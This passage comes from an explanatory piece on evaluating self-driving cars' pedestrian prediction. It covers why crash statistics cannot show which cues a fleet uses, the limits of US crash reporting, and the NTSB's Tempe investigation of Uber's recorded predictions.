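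These figures are strong evidence about safety, but they can't show which cues the cars use. One fleet might predict crossings from people's gait and slow down only for those likely to step out, while another ignores gait and slows down for everyone near the kerb. Both could have seven pedestrian injury crashes, although only the first uses a motion predictor. The crash rate also depends on the range of the sensors, how fast the cars drive and how well they brake.

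A fleet can also have a low crash rate despite wrong predictions, because pedestrians often step back or wait when a car fails to yield. To find out which cues a fleet depends on, researchers would need its recorded inputs and predictions, and would need to change the inputs one at a time, as they do with crossing predictors.

The same limitation applies when Waymo tests its software against a simulated human. Waymo (2026) describes ReD, a model of a careful, competent driver used as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. Software could avoid as many collisions as ReD without using the cues a person would use.

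### What US regulators ask companies to report

In the United States, a federal instruction called the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. According to Waymo, the order covers any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. This gives regulators far more complete crash data than they have for human drivers. But if a car wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, and the pedestrian avoids being hit by jumping back, the company has no contact to report.

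In its Tempe report, the NTSB criticised federal guidance for providing no way to evaluate an automated driving system. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing these systems to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB's recommendations the following March. A self-assessment would provide evidence about a predictor only if it included test results, such as how often the system recognises people crossing away from a crosswalk and whether its predictions remain reliable after it reclassifies a person.

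The Tempe investigators had better evidence because Uber gave them the recorded classifications, predicted paths and planned manoeuvres. They used these records to trace the error to the discarded history and the assumed goals. Regulators could ask for the same records from near misses and from a random sample of ordinary encounters, which would reveal wrong predictions before anyone was hurt.
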